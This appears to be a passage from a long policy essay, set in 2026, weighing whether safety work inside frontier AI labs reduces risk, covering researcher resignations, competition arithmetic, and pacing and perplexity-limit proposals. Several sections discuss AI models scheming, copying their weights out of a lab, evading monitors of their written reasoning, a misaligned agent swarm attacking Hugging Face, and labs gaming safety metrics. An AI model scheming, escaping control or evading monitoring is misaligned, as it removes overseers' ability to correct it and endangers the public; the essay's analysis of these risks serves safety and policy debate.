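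Two days later Joe Benton explained why he too had left. He had managed Anthropic's Scalable Oversight team, according to Hindustan Times' *'We may not survive this'*. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to check directly. Benton was about to join METR, the nonprofit that later reported on the acceleration of Anthropic's research.

Some of Coxon's account supports the critics. He had already worked in the industry when he chose Anthropic for its safety reputation. Within four months he decided that no company could build AGI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown. He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere and told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to force it to do so. If an experienced researcher can overestimate what a sincere lab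 is able to do, the public probably can too.

Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Benton warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

The size of the reaction is harder to interpret. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, even though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Perhaps people had trusted the labs to deal with the danger, which would be false assurance, or perhaps they had not been paying attention.

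On the other hand, the people who contradicted the reassuring picture worked at the labs. Benton and Hubinger both worked on safety and made Anthropic look less safe, and Hubinger did so without resigning. Such warnings would not have come from a lab whose staff didn't worry about extinction. Coxon is weaker evidence for the value of safety teams, because he worked on making models more capable. His case suggests that whistleblowers can also come from outside a lab's safety team.

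The claim sceptics sometimes make, that warnings like these are publicity for powerful products, fits Coxon poorly, since he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He did keep shares in OpenAI, and promised to donate their value to AI safety organisations only after people ridiculed him in November for keeping them.

The warnings got attention, but it is less clear whether they changed what labs or governments did. US Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, ETV Bharat reports. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be unwise to take the company public in 2026, citing safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused the delay or prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. Anthropic's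 record IPO two months later suggests that investors had not lost confidence.

The April Fools' satire joked that governments would surely act if researchers quit in public and put the chance of doom above 10%. Hubinger gave that figure while still in his job, but the US president declined to back a slowdown. Insiders can evidently make people aware of the danger, but this has not yet led to the limits that critics say safety teams prevent. That weakens the claim that false assurance is the main obstacle to regulation. Competition with China and the money at stake may be bigger obstacles.

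As a remedy, Benton wants labs to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessments against minimum standards, according to *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026). These measures would make it harder for a lab to seem safer than it is, without requiring its safety staff to leave.

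### What critics would have to measure

The case that lab efforts do net harm rests mostly on history and on reasoning about incentives. To make it convincing, critics would need to estimate how much sooner AGI will arrive because of safety work that commercial teams would not otherwise have done. They would also need to know how many recruits would otherwise have stayed out of the industry, which labs could find out by asking people when they accept a job. Testing the claim about competitors would require internal records showing whether labs shortened their safety tests when a careful rival caught up.

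Researchers could test for false assurance by randomly assigning voters or legislators to read about a lab with a strong safety team, a weak one or none, then asking how strictly the government should regulate it. If strong and weak teams reduced support for regulation equally, a good researcher who quit and left a weaker team behind would not restore that support. Another group could also read Hubinger's statement, which would show whether a warning from inside a lab outweighs the reassurance.

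Critics would then have to show how much these effects increase the risk. A lost month, like a short pause, matters little if alignment research is decades from finished. Critics who believe it is can't give the lost month much weight, unless they think governments would have used it to agree on limits.

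## The view that early arrival makes lab efforts more valuable

Short timelines can also be a reason to work inside a lab. If AGI arrives in 2027, laws and new institutions won't be ready, and a small number of people at a few companies will make the decisions that matter. A 17 November 2026 update to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a guide to planning for early AGI, puts the median arrival date for AGI at about the end of 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. On that forecast, a law that took 18 months would probably come too late.

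Congress has little to work with so far. In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked to the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it left out some ideas, such as pacing, because they were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language (statement in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). A month later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) offered what he called an early outline of legislation that would include pacing. Meanwhile, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, two American companies dominate the frontier.

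The case for working at an AI lab rests on Amodei's claim, at the start of his essay, that developers can change the chance of disaster from building AI. He thinks the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong.

### Advice for a lab in a hurry

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tries to work out what insiders could do in so little time. He imagines a lab that expects to build AGI by 2027 and promises to follow his advice if it causes no more than three months' delay. He assumes that alignment research produces no breakthroughs and that governments pass no major laws or treaties.

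He thinks the lab must achieve at least two things. First, it must protect its model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, against very capable hackers. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the lab's safeguards, and a model that copied itself out of the lab would also escape those safeguards. Second, the lab must ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully *scheming*, or hiding its own goals while appearing to cooperate. If that AI is trustworthy, it might do 100 years' worth of human safety research in under a year, and the lab could use the results to align its successor.

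Hobbhahn would try to catch a scheming model mainly through the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. He wants labs to keep that reasoning readable and honest even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses five times as expensive. Other AI systems would read the reasoning as the model wrote it. The lab would also use *probes*, simple tests of a model's internal activity that need so little computing power that the lab could run thousands of them. He would prioritize monitoring the agents that work inside the company over monitoring most public chatbots.

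Outsiders would need a lab's help with almost everything on this list, because it requires access to weights, hidden reasoning or internal agents. Hobbhahn still wants labs to publish their plans for others to criticise. He considers his own plan far from good enough, and compares it to giving a car brakes without thinking about seat belts or airbags. He also acknowledges that a company unwilling to wait more than three months may be unwilling to give anything up to keep reasoning readable.

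One reader thought Hobbhahn exaggerated how certain disaster would be if a lab missed part of the plan. They thought readable reasoning and good monitoring would very likely be enough to stop the first research AI from scheming successfully, and that a lab with weaker security might still get lucky. Another pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan leaves governments out, and suggested a short-timeline plan for the US government to oversee AGI development, restrain the race and improve security. Two years later, Hobbhahn's assumption of no major federal law or treaty still holds.

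### If a careful lab doesn't build it, a careless one will

Insiders can do this work at any lab that lets them. Whether a careful lab should compete to build AGI is a separate question. The usual argument for competing is that a worse developer would otherwise build it first.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if lab A builds AGI first and 30% if a rival does. If A's chance of being first rises by 10 percentage points and its rivals' chance falls by the same amount, overall risk falls by 0.10 × (30 − 15), or 1.5 points. But if A's presence also intensifies the race and adds 1.5 points of risk across the industry, that cancels the reduction. In general, A lowers overall risk by competing only if the risk it adds is smaller than the increase in its chance of being first times the gap in risk between A and its rivals.

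The following table uses the same invented numbers and supposes that A starts with a 20% chance of being first.

| Case | A's chance of being first | Risk if A is first | Risk if a rival is first | Risk added by A's presence | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 15% | 30% | 0 | 27% |
| A gains 10 points | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0 | 25.5% |
| A gains 10 points and intensifies the race | 30% | 15% | 30% | 1.5 points | 27% |
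| A gains 10 points but becomes less careful | 30% | 20% | 30% | 0 | 27% |
| A gains nothing, but rivals copy some of its safeguards | 20% | 15% | 28% | 0 | 25.4% |

The 15% and 30% are A's own estimates, and a company has obvious reasons to rate itself favorably. Marcus, in *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, argues that Amodei isn't all that different from OpenAI's Sam Altman. His evidence concerns hype and the military's use of Claude more than the training of safe models, so it doesn't show that the gap is zero. But if A's true figure were 25%, the same 10 points would reduce risk by only 0.5 points. Anthropic has also had accidents like OpenAI's, though less serious. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, blamed them partly on faulty training environments that the company had failed to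 filter out.

Outside inspection would make the estimates more believable. In the same essay, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators desks, badges and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. They could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. He says this work has begun. Evaluators at one lab can only report whether it keeps its promises, so comparing labs would require evaluators at several.

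The calculation also assumes that A stays as careful as it is now. In the table, a rise from 15% to 20% in A's own risk cancels everything it gained by moving ahead. Early arrival leaves less time for commercial pressure to change a company, but that pressure is probably strongest in the last months of a race. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. However, Infobae notes that in September the only step he committed the company to taking alone was letting evaluators in. Every proposal to slow down depended on other companies or governments.

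This view also depends on the first AGI changing how later AGI development goes. If a rival builds its own AGI soon afterwards and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.70, or 40.5%, whichever lab finishes first. The first AGI might shape the rules that later developers must follow, and Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

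The calculation depends on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that the company is great if the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches. If they are far too hard for those approaches, he thinks things look grim for everyone. A careful lab and a careless one might then face risks of 90% and 95%, and shifting 10 percentage points of the chance of building AGI first from the careless lab to the careful one would reduce overall risk by only half a point.

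### The race to the top

Rivals might also become safer. In the last row of the table, their risk falls by just two points, which does slightly more good than moving A ahead by 10 points, because A's rivals are still more likely than A to build AGI.

Amodei calls this the race to the top, and he denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants Anthropic to show that responsible practices are possible, then use market-like forces to spread them. His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media produce a similar effect.

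He acknowledges that although a leading company has more influence on the others, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026) discusses that footnote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better practices, and so draws its rivals into both races. If the best practices are still woefully inadequate, as he believes, this is not worth it, especially when a lab can set an example from second place. He likes the recruiting method and thinks its effects are usually good, but he notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, which would mislead the other company.

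The disagreement depends on how much influence a lab loses by being second and how much it speeds up the field by being first. Suppose lab A has a 30% chance of building AGI first if it leads and a 20% chance if it is second. The risk is 15% if A builds AGI first and 30% if a rival does, but A's example lowers the rivals' figure to 28% if A leads and 28.5% if it is second. Overall risk is then 24.1% if A leads and 25.8% if it doesn't, so leading is better only if speeding up the field adds less than 1.7 percentage points of risk. Amodei has given no estimate of either effect, only his judgement that Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

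Early arrival doesn't help this argument much. A practice spreads when candidates turn down a job, managers ask why, and the company decides to change. A lab could repeat this process many times in ten years, but perhaps only once or twice before the end of 2027. A simple pledge can spread faster. According to Alberto, soon after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman promised to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI, but rivals may not follow through on such pledges.

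### Ten people at a careless lab

A safety team may be able to reduce the danger even if its employer has no interest in setting an example. In *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use potentially misaligned AI systems safely, describes a company in a great hurry. It occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do. Shlegeris thinks that labs this unconcerned are especially likely if AGI comes soon, and that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a comfortable lead.

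The ten employees have little political capital, so the company must find it easier to let them work than to fire them. Their measures must use few resources, and Shlegeris imagines them having about 3% of the company's computing power. They also can't make anyone else's job harder, or the company will undo their work. Within those limits, they could collect evidence of danger to persuade colleagues, install safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape, and try to build a model that people could trust to do further research. Shlegeris concludes that having ten such employees is much better than having none.

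People outside the company could help the ten. If one careless lab is far ahead, Shlegeris suggests that the responsible labs behind it should perhaps prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own models. If several labs are about equally advanced, the ten should, in his view, concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research that benefits everyone to people at more responsible labs.

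Some readers thought that he had overestimated what the ten could do. They would be about 1% of a research staff of 1,000, and one reader guessed that they would get only 0.3% of the computing power, though he thought even this would allow useful work. His bigger objection was that almost anything useful would disturb other people's work. The main exception he could imagine was checking records of the company's internal AI use after the fact. He thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but ten random safety researchers probably wouldn't. Others pointed out that the company might keep information from the team, stop hiring people with safety concerns, or move its most advanced project into a small secret group.

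Even a modest effect could be worthwhile. If a careless lab has a 40% chance of building AGI first and the ten reduce its risk from 30% to 28%, overall risk falls by 0.8 percentage points. They would not have to help the lab win, so they would avoid much of the downside of competing, though their work could still create false assurance.

The argument is strongest where safety staff are scarce. In the discussion, someone who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies says he usually tells them to stay if their employer has very few safety staff. He doesn't apply this to Anthropic, because many others there would try to put reasonable safeguards in place and one more person adds much less.

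### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He acknowledges that most of the danger may lie elsewhere, because a misaligned AI would probably disobey such a document however well he wrote it.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build it. But he considers Anthropic good for the world on balance. Frontier labs are unusually well placed to study the most capable models, publish alarming results, develop good industry standards and support regulation,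 and he expects Anthropic to do more of this than most. He thinks these benefits outweigh its part in speeding up the race.

Carlsmith doubts several steps in this reasoning. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he notes that the comparison may be misleading because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else. He distrusts any hope that depends on the company making a crippling commercial sacrifice. He thinks Anthropic may at some point be in a position where it should drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

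He also separates the value of the company from the value of his own job. Someone can do good at a harmful institution if their own work pushes strongly enough in the other direction, so he would not leave just because Anthropic turned out to do net harm. This makes his decision easier to defend, but it also makes the decision weaker evidence for building a careful lab.

A reader asked why someone who might have to judge whether a model was safe would accept shares that could lose value if he judged it unsafe. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that he would accept the shares for now, partly to donate money and partly for his own security and freedom. His openness helps others judge his views. The conflict also shows why outsiders should be cautious about A's estimate of its own risk, since most of the people who know enough to estimate it have a stake in the result.

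### If every lab reasons this way

One objection is that any lab can claim its rivals are worse. Albergotti reported a version of it from Liron Shapira, who complained that Anthropic makes it acceptable for anybody to build AI. Suppose that three labs each put their own risk at 15% and the others' at 30%. At most one of them can be right. They also can't all raise their chance of being first by 10 points, because those chances can't add up to more than 100%. The harm isn't limited in this way, so if each lab adds 1.5 points of risk by competing, the three together add 4.5 points, even if none of them becomes more likely to win.

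This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. It might seem to follow that a responsible lab should stop, because that is what it wants every lab to do.

Carlsmith gives what may be the best reply, that following a rule meant for everyone makes sense only if others' choices depend on the same reasoning. Some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a lab that stopped would leave AI development to them. Amodei has argued from the same premise, saying flatly in January 2026 that others would continue regardless, according to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

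The reply holds for developers who would never stop, but not for those who would stop if the others did. If the lab heads who backed Amodei's call for a slower pace meant it, the leading labs can't use one another as an excuse. They would still have to worry about developers outside the group, including those in China, but this would justify going only fast enough to stay ahead of them. Carlsmith's position has a similar condition. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to join the right kind of effort to stop everyone, itself included, from building superintelligence before they know how to do it safely.

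It remains unclear when a lab should stop if no such agreement comes. Readers of Carlsmith's post quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself. He would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act rather than dismiss it. Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms gives reason to expect unclear signs, in which case a lab following Karnofsky's rule would keep going unless it expected others to respond.

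## The view that lab efforts matter only if they lead to binding limits

If no lab will stop unless the others do, a rule that applies to all of them might achieve what none can alone. On this view, labs' voluntary efforts matter mainly as preparation for such a rule. Some lab leaders agree with much of this. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

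### Why a common limit costs each lab less

Suppose three labs each have a one-in-three chance of building AGI first. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if the winner worked at full speed and 20% if it spent more time on safety. If one lab slows down alone, its chance of being first might fall to 10%. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 30%, or 29%, so the lab has given up most of its chance of being first to cut the risk by one percentage point. If a rule slows all three equally, each keeps its one-in-three chance and the risk falls to 20%.

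In the expression for the value of lab efforts, *q* is the chance that a steered lab builds AGI. A limit that applies to every lab raises *q* towards 1, because whichever lab builds AGI first will have had to slow down.

The main benefit of voluntary restraint may therefore be that it makes a common limit more likely. If the slow lab's example raises the chance of such a limit by 20 percentage points, the expected benefit is 0.2 × 9, or 1.8 points, nearly twice that of the lab's own slower work. A legislature that wants to limit AI has to know what to measure, who can check it and whether a company can work under the rule. Labs can try out answers before a law is passed. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which is consistent with wanting a law.

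Voluntary efforts can be worth something even without a law. In the example, acting alone still cuts the risk by a point, and Shlegeris's ten employees could catch a dangerous model without action by Congress. The view is easier to defend if it claims only that a common limit would bring a much larger gain.

### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed *coordinated pausing*. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and its rivals would all pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

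In July 2026 employees of the frontier labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have signed. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Because they are asking for the ability to slow down, someone could sign the letter without wanting a slowdown yet. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, adds that pacing will work only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

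Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September with a plan in three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, since some forms of coordination might be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

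In November he turned this plan into five principles for a US law, which Diario TI describes. The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train it or use it internally, as well as when they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Outside evaluators would work in every company. The other two principles would limit the speed of progress directly.

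One proposed rule would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is apt because the wait would have the greatest effect when AI research was going fastest. The table below shows how many generations of models a lab could build in a year if each one helped build the next.

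| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

The real effect would be smaller, since older models could keep working during the wait. A lab might also release several modest improvements, none counted as much more capable than the last. Anthropic has adopted its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), which makes little difference to a lab that needs four months per model.

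The last principle would stop labs from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He proposes no figures for the levels and would let a qualified agency set them.

### Pachocki's shared thresholds

Such an agency could measure models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). On 22 November, he proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs compare their models by perplexity (Pachocki, 2026).

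A language model gives a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave the *N* tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*

*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on text from OpenAI's internal codebase, where a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. When the company reached about 0.76, or 47%, its model began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to work less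 well at those scores, partly because models will recognise tests more often.

He therefore wants developers to commit to shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. He has not said where the first limit should be. The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to the idea.

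A lab can track perplexity without knowing in advance which dangerous ability to test for, but perplexity covers only pretraining. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through later stages of training and through models that reason before they answer. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow that progress.

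Comparing labs is also difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −100 for each. A model that divides the passage into 125 tokens scores 0.8, while one that uses 150 scores 0.67 and appears to have gone past Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this discrepancy, but differences in training data are harder to correct for.

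A lab might also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities the lab cares about. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game, though he agrees that a lab could sabotage its own score. Evaluators inside the company could look for sabotage, which is one reason to take Amodei's first step before setting any numerical limit.

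Stein-Perlman has a deeper objection to limits on what models can do. Labs would keep finding better methods under such limits, so progress might jump when the limits ended or another country stole the results. He prefers to cap labs' computing power, which would slow the research itself. But a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, says in thezvi's article that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If efficiency doubled every six months, a fixed cap would allow four times as much effective computing after a year. A regulator would probably have to lower the cap regularly or combine it with limits on capability.

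### Altman and Brockman's evolving limit

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his five principles, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to restrict how much more intelligent than people AI becomes. They think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to remove the limit. The limit would rise as confidence in safety grew and as people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

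They also want shared standards, so that the more cautious companies don't fall behind. Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The limit is much further from being a usable law than a 60-day wait is, because there is no agreed way to measure how much more intelligent than people an AI is, especially one that is better at mathematics and worse at something else.

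### Whether a law could come in time

Amodei and Pachocki both expect serious danger soon. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Pachocki thinks AI could help bring fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these might outpace progress in monitoring, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

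Few laws take effect that fast. California's SB 53, which mainly requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. If Congress started from Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026 and moved as fast as California, the law would take effect around the end of November 2027, at least two months after the period he warned about. At the EU's pace, it would take effect in 2031. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei himself compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

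A law that came too late to prevent the first disaster could still take effect before AGI arrives. If the median arrival date is the end of 2027, a law that took effect in late November of that year would have slightly better than even odds of coming first. Voluntary restraint could improve those odds if all the leading labs took part. A delay of a few weeks at one company would do little if the law were on course to take effect several months after AGI arrived.

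Legislatures can also move much faster after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks, drawing partly on powers that officials had wanted for years. An AI disaster might create a similar opening, and the resulting law would depend heavily on which proposals were ready. This seems to me the strongest case for preparation by labs under short timelines. If labs had already spent a year testing waiting periods and giving evaluators access, that work could determine what Congress enacts within a month of the disaster.

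### Who would write the rules

Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's November essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks that regulating companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out, which economists call *regulatory capture*.

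Amodei's outline partly answers him. It would exempt smaller companies, allow states to pass stricter laws, and leave frontier companies liable for the harm they caused. A limit on capability would also restrain the leaders first, and their rivals could catch up while the leaders waited at a threshold.

The objection is stronger against the testing and auditing rules. If compliance cost $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily afford it, but a start-up about to reach the frontier might give up. Large labs also have much of the expertise that a regulator would need, and Anthropic has already drafted its own bill. Congress could reduce the danger, but not remove it, by paying for independent testers and making the agency publish the reasons for its decisions. Someone who thinks that AGI may kill everyone will probably accept some protection for incumbents in exchange for a limit. Le Pogam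 evidently worries more about a few companies and officials controlling the technology.

### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord relies on self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Associated Press reported that he also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

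President Trump's term lasts until January 2029. Until then, a federal limit needs his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress. This is a serious obstacle if AGI arrives in 2027 but hardly matters if it arrives in 2035. Supporters of limits can work through the states in the meantime, which helps explain why Amodei opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws. They can also try to make the accord more specific. Altman hopes that discussing perplexity will help the companies agree on the standards they promised.

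China's government has agreed to talk, but not to slow down. In September, it and the US government set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned further discussions. Amodei welcomed the channel, but he wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China and to limit its remote use of data centres.

China matters a great deal to his plan. He hopes a slowdown will provide an extra year or two for alignment research, but he says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only American labs slowed down, Chinese developers could catch up before that time had passed. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but they might also make Beijing less willing to accept a common limit. Even so, a limit that used up six months of the lead would provide six months for alignment research.

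Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for including China and other countries from the start. It proposes a United Nations process for verifying frontier AI, modelled on arms control, and a body with the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. That would cover the right countries, but negotiating it would probably take longer than passing an American law.

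The existence of rival developers is also the basis for what Pachocki considers the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki writes that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Amodei's exemption for safety work would help with defensive research but might not cover a new model that hospitals or power companies wanted to use for protection.

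### Why some want a full halt

Other critics, such as Congressman Greg Casar, say that slowing AI development is not enough. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar says that people must ban any AI too powerful for them to control.

Pacing works only if somebody can tell when it is safe to continue. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence of this or is likely to find out soon. Davidmanheim would therefore begin by stopping all training and let developers resume only under agreed rules. Pacing may also provide too little time, since even ten waits of 75 days add up to about two years, far short of the 25 years in Soares's example. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei has to believe excellent engineering and moderate caution can make the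 risk acceptable. Someone who doesn't believe this has no reason to support a short delay before the same systems are built.

Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely. It would be harder to get Trump and Beijing to agree to a halt than to a 60-day wait. But pacing and a halt could turn out to be the same in practice. If a law forbade labs to cross a threshold without convincing evidence of safety, and no lab could produce any, they would all have to stop there. The difference between the two policies would then depend on who judged the evidence and whether labs could continue while the judges were unsure.

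## Who would build AGI, and which arrival dates deserve the most effort

If AGI arrives soon, today's labs are more likely to be the ones that build it, but they will have less time to prepare. Whether early arrival makes acting through those labs more or less valuable depends on which effect is larger.

### Three arrival dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This milestone is narrower than AGI and would probably come first.

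If AGI arrives by 2027, one of today's leading American labs will very likely have built it. Governments and most industries will have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement will cover the technology. If it arrives around 2035, an American project will probably still be ahead, but China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it learns to make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's labs by then. If it arrives around 2045, the US and China are about equally likely to be ahead.

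One of the two researchers who supplied the note's estimates gives the US a 95% chance of beating China to AGI if it arrives in 2027, 80% if it arrives in 2035 and 50% if it arrives in 2045. The chance that today's labs win must fall faster, since other American projects can displace them. Suppose today's labs have an even chance of still leading American AI in 2035. Their combined chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so each of four equal labs has a 10% chance, compared with about 24% in 2027.

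Forethought also expects people who care about safety to lose influence over time. Many of them now work at or with the leading labs. They would find it harder to reach the people running a government project, and harder still if the leading project were Chinese. This is a reason to put more effort into early dates, as is the greater chance that today's labs would be the ones to build AGI then.

### How far behind the competitors are

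Measurements from 2026 fit this picture of the near future. Many compare the best proprietary models with the best *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of China's position.

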